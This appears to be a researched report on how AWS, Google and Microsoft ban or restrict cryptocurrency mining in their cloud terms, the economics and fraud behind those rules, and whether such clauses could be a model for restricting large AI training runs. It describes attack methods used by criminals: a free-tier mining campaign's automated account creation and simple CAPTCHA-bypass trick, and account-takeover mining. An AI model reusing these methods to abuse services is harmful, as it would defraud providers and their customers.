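# Cloud providers' bans on cryptocurrency mining and whether they are a precedent for refusing AI workloads

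## What is a ban on a class of workloads?

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing hardware, from Amazon and Google to small hosting firms. A workload is a computing task that a customer runs on a provider's machines, such as serving a website or training an AI model. A workload-class ban excludes one kind of workload, whoever runs it and whether or not it is legal. Such bans are rare, and providers mostly let customers run whatever software they like. The main exception is cryptocurrency mining, which large providers forbid or allow only with written approval.

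Bans on mining are relevant to AI because AI developers rent machines from some of the same companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute providers should help enforce rules on advanced AI, and that they could do some of this without waiting for a law, by writing conditions on AI development into their terms of service. The mining ban is an existing rule of roughly that kind.

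### Renting a computer

Cloud computing is the trade in rented computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, calls the relevant kind "infrastructure as a service". The customer rents processing, storage and network capacity and can run arbitrary software on it, including an operating system. Customers order machines as they need them, without dealing with a person at the provider, and a meter records what they use. The provider therefore ordinarily doesn't ask what a machine is for before handing it over.

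The customer usually gets a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, a layer of the provider's software, runs these virtual machines and keeps each customer's code and data apart from the others'. Some customers rent a whole server with no hypervisor ("bare metal") and manage all the software themselves. Even then, the provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out.

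For AI work, customers rent servers with accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. The most familiar is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is built for a narrower range of tasks, mainly the large matrix operations inside AI systems, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the USCC, a US commission on relations with China, compiled for Congress. People also use GPUs for graphics, scientific simulation and mining some cryptocurrencies, so renting GPUs does not show what a customer is using them for.

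The provider owns or operates the hardware, runs the hypervisor and the network, sends the bill and can cut an account off. Its view of what happens inside the machines is patchier. Heim and colleagues sorted the information by how close it lies to the customer's actual work:

- Providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses from which customers log in, although a determined customer can fake much of this.
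- They know which machines a customer ordered and for how many hours, because they charge for them. A customer can hardly falsify that.
- They collect telemetry, meaning measurements of how the hardware is being used, such as power draw and the traffic between servers. Some also record how busy the cores and memory of each accelerator are.
- They do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data, and they design their systems so that they cannot.

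That last limit is partly a matter of engineering and partly a promise. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), promises in its customer agreement not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to run the service or comply with the law. But its service terms require customers to provide information about their content on reasonable request, so that AWS can check whether they are complying with the contract.

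### Mining

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record transactions in a shared ledger with no central bookkeeper, so they need a way to decide who adds the next batch, or block, of transactions. One way is proof-of-work mining. A miner takes a proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length with no predictable relation to it. If the output is below a target set by the network's rules, the miner adds the block and receives newly created coins. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, since no known method works better than guessing. With a 256-bit hash and a target T, each try succeeds with probability T/2²⁵⁶, so a miner needs about 2²⁵⁶/T tries on average, while anyone else can check the winning answer with almost no work.

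Because a small miner working alone might wait years for a reward, most join a mining pool. The SEC's *Statement on Certain Proof-of-Work Mining Activities* (2025), issued by staff of the US securities regulator, describes how a pool operator coordinates the members' machines, takes a fee and commonly shares out the rewards in proportion to the computing each member contributed. Some pools pay for every valid piece of work even when the pool finds no block. Pools make it easy to mine on somebody else's computer, since the miner needs no clients and hardly any data. Almost any machine with a network connection will earn something, whether the miner rents it, gets it free or has stolen the use of it, though the earnings may not cover the rent.

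### Training, inference and FLOP

Training produces or updates an AI model. The software works through a large amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of a finished model on new input, as when a chatbot answers a question. Heim and colleagues also distinguish the design experiments before a big training run and the later refinement of a trained model on a smaller dataset, often called fine-tuning. Training includes both a student's exercise and the development of a leading commercial model, which is one reason the size of the job matters so much below.

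The usual unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a chip, typically a multiplication or an addition. (A chip's speed is its number of operations per second, and writers often abbreviate that in a confusingly similar way.) The total for a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds.

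Some rules apply only to training runs above a certain number of FLOP, which policy writers call a compute threshold. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needs about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip speed and the 40% are round numbers chosen for illustration, but the total is realistic. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the international scientific assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

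### How a class ban differs from other rules

Most restrictions in a cloud contract depend on something other than the type of computation. Amazon's contract, for example, has rules about content, conduct and customers. The AWS acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the service, forbids content that promotes child sexual exploitation. This is a rule about content, because the same web server is acceptable with one set of files on it and forbidden with another. The policy also restricts what customers do to others, forbidding attacks on other people's systems and the sending of spam. Finally, AWS restricts who can be a customer. Each customer must affirm that it, its owners and its banks are not under sanctions or on any government's list of restricted parties. A company on such a list may not rent a machine for any purpose.

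Suppose a registered company opens an account in its own name, proves its identity, pays every invoice on time and uses its rented GPUs to mine a cryptocurrency in a country where mining is legal. It stores nothing illegal, appears on no sanctions list and attacks nobody. In the United States, SEC staff consider that this kind of mining does not involve an offer or sale of securities, so the miner has nothing to register with the SEC. (Their statement has no legal force and covers only securities law.) The company has broken none of the rules in the previous paragraph, but AWS still refuses the work because its service terms of May 2026 exclude mining, with no exception for lawful or paying customers. The clause would not apply if the company ran the same GPUs at full load for the same month to render an animated film.

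Honest mining shows what a class ban adds better than criminal mining does, because other rules already cover much of the criminal kind. Cryptojacking is mining on computers or cloud accounts taken over without the owner's consent, and rules against breaking into systems already forbid it. Free-tier abuse is mining on free trials or free allowances, often through many fake accounts. Providers can deal with much of it under rules that don't mention mining. AWS, for instance, forbids anyone to use its services in a way intended to avoid fees or exceed usage limits.

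The kind of rule also determines what a provider has to find out before it can act. A sanctions rule requires it to know the customer's identity, a content rule requires somebody to see the content, and a conduct rule requires evidence of harm or at least of risk. AWS may suspend a customer whose use could adversely affect its systems or other customers, but it has to determine this reasonably in the particular case. A class ban removes that inquiry, since a harmless miner is in breach as much as a harmful one. The provider only has to establish what kind of computation is running. The rule is therefore simple to state, but enforcing it depends heavily on recognising the workload, which the provider mostly has to do from outside, without reading the code.

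### Four forms of the rule

A provider that objects to a kind of workload does not have to exclude it completely. The flat ban just described is the strictest form, and Amazon adopted it only recently. In August 2025 the same clause still let AWS customers mine if they had the company's written approval beforehand. This was a prior-approval rule, which forbids a kind of workload unless the provider has agreed to it in writing. The two forms differ by only a few words, but a prior-approval rule is more work for the provider, because somebody has to receive the requests, judge them by some standard and keep track of who has permission for what. A flat ban avoids this work but excludes any miners the provider might have been willing to serve.

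A narrower ban applies only to machines that customers use for free. In free-tier terms dating from 2018, AWS forbade mining under its free offers and reserved the right to charge violators standard rates or suspend them. The option to charge standard rates suggests that AWS objected more to customers using its machines for free in this way than to mining itself. Google Cloud's free trial terms also include a clause against mining.

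The remaining form is a cap on size. The same free-trial terms limit a customer to eight processor cores at once on Google Cloud's virtual-machine service. This is not strictly a workload-class rule, because it limits every task equally. It is easy to enforce, since the provider can refuse to allocate a ninth core without knowing what the customer is running. A cap becomes a class rule when it applies only to a particular kind of computation, as in "no training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP". To enforce that, the provider again has to distinguish training from other workloads.

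A ban can also combine these forms. Heim and colleagues consider a regulation under which providers would withhold computing power for any training run above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained the necessary approval. This combines a size cap with a prior-approval rule, though the approval might come from a public authority rather than the provider.

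Some of these options look unpromising for AI. A flat ban on training would exclude students as well as the largest laboratories, and a company that rents out AI accelerators seems unlikely to adopt one. A ban confined to free tiers would miss training runs on the scale of 10²⁶ operations, which nobody does on a free trial. Prior approval and size caps suit large training runs better, but they are less suited to stopping a particular hazardous workload, which may be small. For example, a model trained mainly on biological sequences may differ from a harmless one chiefly in its training data, and Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify such details without directly observing the customer's code or data.

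The question is whether compute providers could and would use any of these forms of ban, alone or in combination, to refuse unapproved large training runs or particular hazardous AI workloads, as they now refuse miners.

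## What do cloud providers' terms say about mining?

AWS and Microsoft ban cryptocurrency mining outright, though both used to allow it with prior approval. AWS's ban is one sentence long. By June 2026, Microsoft had cut its rule, which covers Azure and its other online services, to the three words "to mine cryptocurrency" in a list of forbidden uses. Google still lets paying customers mine if it has agreed in writing beforehand.

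### How Google's rule grew

Google forbade mining on its free trial by February 2017. That month a user of Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, posted the clause under the title *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (2017), roughly "The Google Cloud free trial prohibits cryptocurrency mining". The user found the ban unsurprising but thought it curious that Google had singled out mining among the many ways to waste free machines, and supposed that miners had become too numerous to ignore. This was an outsider's guess, but AWS had also banned mining on its free tier by August 2018.

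Paying customers had more freedom at first. Google's standard terms of June 2018 forbade them to resell its services, open extra accounts to avoid fees or run a telephone service (Google, 2018). Mining was not on this list or among the grounds for suspension. Google could still have removed a miner, because the terms let it end the contract whenever it liked.

Google (2019) introduced the first rule for paying customers in November of that year. The rule let Google suspend a customer immediately if it believed that the customer's use could harm its services, its network or other customers, and said that such use "may include" mining without Google's prior written approval. Mining was not yet a breach in itself. In the terms of the previous section, this was a conduct rule that gave a class of workload as an example.

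Nine months later, in August, Google (2020) added unapproved mining to the list of things customers must not do and removed it from the sentence about harm, where it had been an example. From then on, a customer who mined without approval was in breach even if nobody thought the mining harmful. The customer also had to defend Google against any third-party lawsuit arising from the breach.

Google has barely changed the wording since. The clause reads the same in the terms that Google (2025) published in October, which also brought Google Workspace, the company's email and office software, under the same contract. Google's public log of changes to the main contract mentions no change to the mining rule from September 2022 to June 2026, though its entries are brief summaries and could omit a small edit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Google extended the rule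 further in October 2026, so that customers also need approval to mine using AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. The site's summary is machine-written, but it is specific about the change.

The acceptable use policy that Google (2025) published that October does not mention mining. The clause on mining is in the main contract instead. A customer who violates the acceptable use policy normally gets 24 hours to correct the problem, whereas Google may immediately suspend a customer who breaks the main contract's restrictions. However, the clause in which Google reserves the right to investigate customers, if necessary by reviewing their data, refers only to violations of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, it gives Google no express right to look through a customer's files merely to find out whether the customer is mining. Google might argue that a particular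 miner was also disrupting its services, which the policy does forbid.

The company also treats customers differently according to who is paying:

- On the free trial, Google Cloud bans mining outright. The trial terms prevail over the main contract where the two conflict, so approval under the main contract would not help. The ban lapses when the customer upgrades to an ordinary account, and the approval rule takes over.
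- For customers who spend promotional credits, Google requires written consent, which it may revoke at any time and at its sole discretion.
- Ordinary paying customers need prior written approval, and the clause says nothing about revoking it.

### Microsoft and AWS drop the approval route

Microsoft's rule for paying customers came later, taking effect on 1 December 2022 across all the company's online services. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022) reports that the change went unnoticed until someone posted about it in a Microsoft forum about two weeks later. Microsoft justified the rule by citing the risk of disruption and fraud.

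The rule applied to new licences immediately and to existing ones at their next renewal. A customer could therefore hold some Microsoft licences with the mining rule and others without it. BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* quotes guidance in which Microsoft acknowledged this.

At some point between then and June 2026, Microsoft deleted the words about approval. The omission seems deliberate, because another item in the same list bans using the services where a failure could kill or seriously injure somebody, "except in accordance with" a separate section on high-risk use. Microsoft also promises that a subscription's terms will not change until the customer renews it or buys a new one, so some customers may still be entitled to ask for approval under older contracts.

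The AWS change is easier to date. Clause 1.25 of the service terms changed between 8 August 2025, when it still offered the approval route, and 5 May 2026, when ConductAtlas first captured the flat wording. The version dated 13 October 2026 keeps that wording.

Neither company's terms explain why it stopped offering approval. Microsoft's 2022 arguments do not explain it either, because they are reasons to restrict mining and are compatible with considering requests case by case. Anyone who hopes to apply prior approval to large training runs would want to know why two of the largest providers tried it for mining and gave it up. Without their reasons, or any figures on how many customers applied, the change is weak evidence about whether a prior-approval rule can work.

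The general clauses for AWS's Beijing region, which the Chinese company Sinnet operates, mostly follow the AWS text word for word but leave out the mining clause (Sinnet, 2026). Another part of the contract or Chinese law could still forbid mining there. Sinnet's terms also require customers who use the region to offer generative AI services in China to complete the security assessments and official filings that the law demands. So at least one cloud contract already makes a kind of AI use conditional on steps involving the state, although the clause concerns services offered to users and does not mention the size of a training run.

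### The clauses side by side

| Provider and customers | Wording on mining | Form of rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, free trial | "may not use the Services to engage in mining cryptocurrency" | Flat ban, free use only | By February 2017; still in the terms in 2026 |
| AWS, older free-tier offers | "may not use AWS Services under any Offers to mine for cryptocurrency" | Flat ban, free use only | August 2018 |
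| Google, paying customers | Harmful use "may include" mining without prior written approval | Ground for suspension | November 2019 |
| Google, paying customers | "to engage in cryptocurrency mining without Google's prior written approval" | Prior approval | August 2020; same wording in October 2025 |
| Microsoft, online services | "to mine cryptocurrency without Microsoft's prior written approval" | Prior approval | From 1 December 2022, according to BetaNews |
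| Microsoft, online services | "to mine cryptocurrency" | Flat ban | By June 2026 |
| AWS, all services | "to mine cryptocurrency without our prior written approval" | Prior approval | August 2025 |
| AWS, all services | "to mine cryptocurrency" | Flat ban | By 5 May 2026 |
| Oracle and DigitalOcean | Ban on mining without approval (paraphrase) | Prior approval | December 2022, according to SiliconANGLE |

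Providers can introduce such rules quickly. Google can post a material change to its cloud contract and apply it 30 days later. Customers who object may stop using the services, and continued use counts as consent. Microsoft waits for renewal, which is slower, but it doesn't have to negotiate with each customer either. A provider could use its standard terms to restrict AI training within about a month, if it was willing to lose the customers who objected.

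### What counts as mining

None of the clauses for paying customers defines mining. AWS and Google capitalise the terms that their contracts define, such as "End Users", but leave mining in lower case. Microsoft uses three words and does not define them. Readers therefore have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning, which works well for a customer who runs Bitcoin software but less well for activities that resemble Bitcoin mining less closely.

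The clauses also set no minimum scale. A student who runs a miner on one processor core for ten minutes to see how it works breaks AWS's rule as clearly as someone who mines on a thousand GPUs for a year. A rule on AI training would almost certainly need a minimum.

Whether a computation is mining depends partly on its purpose. The clauses forbid using the provider's machines to mine, but they allow other uses of hash functions, such as checking that a file has not changed. This distinction rarely causes trouble in practice, because few people have another reason to make billions of guesses at a hash that satisfies a particular cryptocurrency's rules.

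Running a node is a more common borderline case. A node is a computer that keeps a copy of a cryptocurrency's ledger, checks new transactions and passes them on to other nodes. It doesn't have to try to win the next block, so running one is not mining in the ordinary sense. Google evidently sees a difference, since its terms forbid unapproved mining but its website lists Blockchain Node Engine, a product that hosts and manages nodes for customers.

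Whether these terms cover staking is a little less clear. Some cryptocurrencies have replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which participants lock up coins as a deposit and the network chooses who adds the next block, largely in proportion to their deposits. Participants earn new coins for maintaining the ledger, as miners do, but gain almost nothing by using more computing power. Most people in the field would not call this mining, and the plain wording of the AWS, Microsoft and Google clauses does not cover it. A provider can explicitly exclude such activities, and the German hosting company Hetzner has a wider ban on blockchain uses.

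The short clauses leave the provider to decide harder cases. For example, the operator of a mining pool might coordinate it from a cloud server while the members do all the guessing on machines at home. On a narrow reading, the operator isn't using the cloud to mine, because the rented server makes no guesses. But Microsoft's clause could easily support the opposite reading, since the server is an essential part of a mining operation. Some networks also pay participants in the network's own coins for storing data or running AI models, and some of these networks call the participants miners. A customer serving an ordinary AI model on rented GPUs could therefore be mining, as the network uses the word.

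### Who answers for the users

Many cloud customers let other people run software on the machines they rent. A university might give students accounts on a shared cluster, and a software company might run test programs that its users upload. If one of these people starts mining, the provider usually has no contract with that person, so all three companies hold the customer responsible to some degree.

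The terms differ in strictness. AWS customers must not "facilitate or allow" mining by their end users, and "allow" could imply that the customer knew about the mining, or at least failed to act. Microsoft's list of prohibited uses applies to the customer and to anyone who gains access through the customer, and it also forbids helping or encouraging others to violate it. Google's terms are the strictest as written. Customers must not allow end users to mine without approval, and a separate clause requires them to *ensure* that those users comply with the contract. Although the same clause asks only for commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, Google makes customers responsible for any use of their accounts, so a company may not have a good contractual defence if a cryptojacker steals its password.

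In their mining clauses, providers already make customers responsible for the workloads of people who use the service through them. This may be more useful for AI than the ban itself, because a rule that covered only a customer's own training would be easy to avoid. For example, a small company could rent GPUs from a large cloud and let its own clients train models on them. The mining clauses don't specify how customers should find out what those people are doing.

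AWS's mining clause can apply even outside its data centres. The company installs servers called Outposts in customers' buildings, where the customer supplies the power and much of the physical security. AWS applies its service terms to the services on those machines too, so a customer may not use them to mine even on its own premises and with its own electricity. In its terms for learners, AWS also forbids people to mine with the content of its training courses.

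### How customers got approval

How much mining a prior-approval rule allows depends on how readily the provider grants approval, and there is little public information about this. Microsoft said the most. In guidance that BetaNews quotes, the company suggested that customers seek written approval before mining "regardless of the term of a subscription", including customers whose existing licences did not yet contain the mining rule. These customers had no obvious contractual duty to ask, but asking would have avoided a dispute at renewal.

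A Microsoft spokesperson also told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the company might consider permitting mining for testing and research on security detections, according to SiliconANGLE. For example, a security team might run a miner on purpose to see whether its alarms go off. That would not cover a business that wants to mine for profit. BetaNews noted at the time that Microsoft had not revealed its criteria for granting permission.

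Microsoft's current terms no longer give the security team a way to request approval, though it could still try to negotiate a special agreement. Whether the standard terms include an approval process therefore matters less than it seems to for a large customer with a lawyer and an account manager. But it probably determines whether a small customer who accepts those terms can mine.

Google's contract adds only that email counts as written approval. The clause has no criteria for approval, no deadline for an answer and no way to appeal a refusal. AWS's old clause required "our prior written approval" without explaining how to get it.

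No list of approved miners appears to be public for any of the three companies, nor any count of requests and refusals. They may have approved some miners without the public knowing. Google's contract, for example, forbids either side to publish a press release or blog post about the customer's use of the services without the other's written consent. Still, it is quite possible that these rules worked as flat bans for nearly everyone, and that few commercial miners thought it worth applying.

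This limits what we can learn from the mining clauses about approving AI workloads. They show that a provider can add an approval requirement to a standard contract in very few words, but they give almost no evidence about what information an applicant would have to submit or whether a provider would ever refuse a valuable customer.

These terms may not cover the most important AI customers. Google states that its online terms do not apply to a customer who has signed a separate "offline" contract for the same account, and AWS's service terms likewise refer to an "other agreement" that may govern a customer's use. Such contracts are generally private. A developer that wants tens of thousands of accelerators for several months has strong reason to negotiate one, so a new clause in the public terms might bind thousands of small customers but not the few that can afford the largest training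 runs. To reach those few, the provider would have to add the clause to each negotiated contract, and customers have more power to resist it there.

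## Why do cloud providers ban mining?

Renting a machine to mine on costs far more than the mining earns, so it makes sense mainly for people who don't pay the rent. Some have broken into another customer's account, some use free trials, and some run up bills they never pay. A provider that bans mining therefore loses very few paying customers.

### What an hour of mining earns

Monero is a suitable example because people mine it on ordinary server processors. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, which the large clouds don't rent out. Ethereum, once the main currency mined on GPUs, stopped using proof of work in September 2022.

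The Monero network issues about 0.6 XMR (the currency's unit) every two minutes, according to Monero.how's *Monero mining calculator*, however many computers are competing for it. A miner can expect a share of the new coins equal to its share of all the guesses:

coins per hour = (machine's hash rate ÷ whole network's hash rate) × coins issued per hour,

where the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Kryptex's *AMD EPYC 9354 CPU*, a page from a mining company's online calculator, gives figures for a server processor with 32 cores as of 18 September 2026. They work out at about 0.92 XMR a year, then worth $508. The rent in the table is an assumption, a round number in line with the list prices of large clouds for 32 cores.

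| One hour of mining Monero on 32 server cores | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guesses, at 33,800 a second | 122 million |
| Coins earned | 0.000105 XMR |
| Value of the coins | 5.8 cents |
| Electricity for the processor, at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.1 cents |
| Rent paid to the provider (assumed) | $1.50 |
| Customer's loss | $1.44 |

The customer gets back about 4 cents of each dollar. Even at a tenth of the assumed rent, the customer would lose about 9 cents an hour. Other data imply similar or lower earnings. WhatToMine, another calculator, estimates that a larger set-up earns 34 cents an hour, which scales down to 5.4 cents for this processor. Network figures that Kryptex published in June, when one XMR cost $347, imply 3.3 cents. The processor could also mine four other currencies on Kryptex's list, but all pay less than Monero.

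A higher coin price would not help cloud miners for long. Monero would have to become about 26 times as valuable, without attracting any more miners, to cover the rent. In practice, people with their own hardware and cheap electricity would start mining well before that, and each new machine would reduce everyone else's share. Competition therefore tends to push earnings down towards the costs of the cheapest miners. Because cloud customers also have to pay for the provider's buildings, staff and profit, they can hardly compete with these miners, let alone with thieves who pay nothing.

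In February 2022, before Microsoft restricted mining for paying Azure customers, a user asked on its support forum whether those customers could mine (Ex DrEAMeR, 2022, *Can we do crypto mining in azure pay as you go subscription?*). Stanislav Zhelyazkov, an outside expert, answered that they could, but advised against it because mining would cost them more than they earned.

Mining does make sense for a company that has already paid for a year's use of a server and has nothing to run on it overnight. The company loses nothing and gains about 6 cents an hour. The same applies to promotional credit that would otherwise expire. At 4 cents on the dollar, a customer could turn $300 of credit into about $12 worth of coins, which is very little for one person but adds up for someone with thousands of accounts.

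### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over a company's cloud account can mine on it at the company's expense, so it doesn't matter to the thief that mining is an inefficient use of the machines. Mining is also convenient, because the thief doesn't have to find anything valuable in the account or a buyer for it.

ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* describes an early Google study that found attackers had used most of the compromised machines for mining. They took over some machines within 30 minutes. Google's analysts concluded that the attackers were scanning the company's whole range of internet addresses rather than targeting particular customers.

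Google later published figures on this in Threat Horizons, its regular series of reports on attacks against cloud customers. Mining was the aim of 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024, according to quotations in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024). In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, Chuvakin wondered why mining was less prominent in the next report.

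Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes attackers installing mining software about 48 hours after the disclosure of a serious flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The report also breaks down attackers' aims in the cloud-related incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled across several providers. Attackers sought data in 73% of these incidents, and the breakdown has no category for mining. Mandiant's cases probably underrepresent mining, because a company is more likely to call in outside investigators over stolen customer records than over a miner that it can delete.

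According to the report, intruders got into Google Cloud accounts through vulnerable software in 44.5% of cases and through weak or missing passwords in 27.2%. A customer may therefore keep its password safe and still end up hosting a miner. Stolen credentials remain important elsewhere, though. Aviatrix, a security company, describes a 2025 campaign in which attackers used them to mine on AWS accounts.

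More recently, Business Standard (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike found a 171% rise in cloud-focused crime over its reporting period. This figure combines mining with credential theft and the abuse of AI services, so it doesn't show whether mining itself increased.

### Free accounts

Providers give away small amounts of computing to attract customers who may pay later. One free account earns a miner almost nothing, so a free-tier miner needs many accounts and a cheap way to open them.

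The best-documented case is PurpleUrchin, a campaign by a group in South Africa that researchers call Automated Libra. The security company Sysdig exposed it in October 2022 after finding 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Using CAPTCHA Bypass Tactics in Freejacking Campaign on GitHub* (2023). GitHub is Microsoft's site for storing and testing software, and the other two also run software for their users. But researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own files and counted over 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku, according to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*.

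At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Its software filled in the registration form and passed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated users, by picking out the picture of a spiral galaxy. The program inverted the colours of each picture, measured how lopsided the distribution of red values was and chose the picture with the lowest score, which required no real image recognition. It then read GitHub's confirmation code from a Gmail inbox and created an access token for the new account.

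The mining ran on GitHub Actions, a service developers use to test their code automatically whenever they change it. For each account, the group generated a workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub's machines. One version contained 64 jobs, each of which picked one of five configurations at random and started mining software. At first, this would have looked to GitHub like a developer running an unusually large number of tests.

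Free-tier mining can cost the provider far more than the miner earns. Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and other providers $7 to $10. At those rates, a provider would spend more than $100,000 for the group to mine one XMR, then worth $146, according to *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts*. The estimate seems high, since mining one XMR on the rented server in the table above would take about 9,500 hours and cost some $14,000 at the assumed full price. Free accounts are slow and often short-lived, which might explain part of the gap. Even $14,000 is about 100 times what the coin was worth in 2022.

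Besides PurpleUrchin's use of free allowances, Unit 42 found accounts that the group had probably opened with fake or stolen card details and then abandoned without paying the bill. One of the largest of these debts was only $190. Few providers would take legal action over that amount, but thousands of such debts would be expensive.

### Unpaid bills

Cloud providers usually let established customers use machines first and pay later. Charles O. Parks III of Nebraska exploited this on a much larger scale than PurpleUrchin did with any single account. Between January and August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million in computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Prosecutors called this cryptojacking, but Parks had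 opened the accounts himself, under various names and through companies including MultiMillionaire LLC.

A new customer can't normally rent millions of dollars' worth of machines at once. Parks persuaded the providers to raise his limits and postpone his bills, and deflected their questions about suspicious usage and unpaid balances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). He told one provider that he was building an online training company to teach 10,000 students simultaneously, which explained why he would suddenly need so much computing, but there was no such company and there were no students.

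Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Parks had five accounts at one of the providers and twice began using a new one within a day of a suspension for non-payment and fraud. Reddick values the coins at over $970,000 in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. One provider lost $2.5 million and the other more than $969,000. Prosecutors did not name the companies, but DCD inferred from their descriptions and headquarters that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft, in *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*.

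Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, leaving the amount of restitution for later.

In a similar earlier case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a man from Singapore named Ho used the stolen identity and credit card details of a Californian video-game developer to open accounts at several American providers. Ho also persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer his bills, and mined Bitcoin and Ethereum between October 2017 and February 2018, after cryptocurrency prices had surged.

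Parks's results are also a check on the worked example, because they come from a real operation in a very good year for mining. He mined about 28 cents' worth of coins per dollar of computing, seven times the return in the table, but he would still have lost more than $2.5 million if he had paid his bills.

The case also shows that a ban lets a provider act sooner than rules against fraud do. A provider can't prove non-payment until a bill is overdue, and by then a miner with a high limit may have used a great deal of computing. With a ban, it can close the account as soon as it recognises the mining. Microsoft had no such ban for paying customers in 2021. AWS probably had none either, since it was still restricting mining only on its free tier in December 2022, according to Neowin's *Microsoft bans crypto mining on its online services*.

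### The stated reasons and some others

When Microsoft restricted mining for paying customers in December 2022, a spokesperson told *The Register* that mining could disrupt or impair the company's services and was often linked to fraud and to attackers' use of customers' resources, SiliconANGLE reports. Microsoft told the companies that resell its services that the change would help limit fraud damage to their customers' subscriptions, according to BetaNews.

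Fraud is the more convincing reason. Mining is a good warning sign of fraud because it loses money for customers who pay their own cloud bills. A provider that finds a new customer mining on hundreds of machines can reasonably suspect that someone else will end up paying, even before it knows who opened the account.

The argument about disruption is weaker for paying customers. SiliconANGLE objected that clouds charge for what people use, so it was unclear why heavy use should be a problem. A customer who rents whole processor cores has paid to use them constantly, and a film studio may keep them busy for weeks. Disruption is more plausible on cheap shared machines, because providers price them on the assumption that most customers will leave them idle most of the time, and miners never do. But a provider could limit sustained use of those machines without mentioning mining.

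Outsiders have suggested further motives:

- *The Register* speculated that Microsoft feared unpaid bills after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022. This is really a version of the fraud argument, with insolvent customers as well as dishonest ones.
- SiliconANGLE suggested that Microsoft might want to keep its distance from an industry in the middle of a scandal. That may have affected the timing, but Google had made the same rule more than two years earlier.
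- Coinspeaker's *Microsoft Bans Cryptocurrency Mining on Azure* mentions reports of capacity shortages at Microsoft's data centres. Miners who don't pay do take machines from customers who would. If there were few paying miners, however, excluding them would have freed very little.

Energy is a weak explanation for the original bans. In the worked example, the processor rents for $1.50 an hour and uses about 1 cent of electricity in that time, so a paying miner's rent would more than cover the power. Electricity has since become scarcer relative to demand. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) reports that large American mining companies are turning power capacity over to AI, under leases of 10 to 15 years with the biggest cloud companies. This scarcity may have made AWS and Microsoft less willing to approve miners, but neither has said so.

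The order in which the rules appeared also suggests that providers were mainly concerned about people who don't pay. Like Google and AWS, Microsoft restricted free machines first. By June 2021 its terms excluded mining from free and student accounts, according to a reply in *Is it possible to mine cryptocurrency in azure?*, a thread on its support forum. Providers would have had little reason to start with the smallest users if their main concern had been energy or reputation.

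Theft alone does not explain a ban, however, because criminals now steal AI services in much the same way. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that victims have faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, describes an attacker who made over 500,000 requests to language models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Google's researchers linked the attacker to a service that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month. Providers have not banned language models in response, which have many honest paying users. Banning a whole class of workload makes commercial sense when it both attracts thieves and has few customers worth keeping.

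### What a provider gives up

A provider that bans mining loses some legitimate users, including students who want to see how mining works, security teams testing their alarms and companies with idle prepaid machines. Some speculators may also mine at a loss, hoping the coins will rise in value, although buying the coins would be cheaper. Most of these users would need few machines or would use ones they had already paid for. Neowin noted in 2022 that it was unclear how many miners Microsoft's rule affected, and no provider seems to have published a figure.

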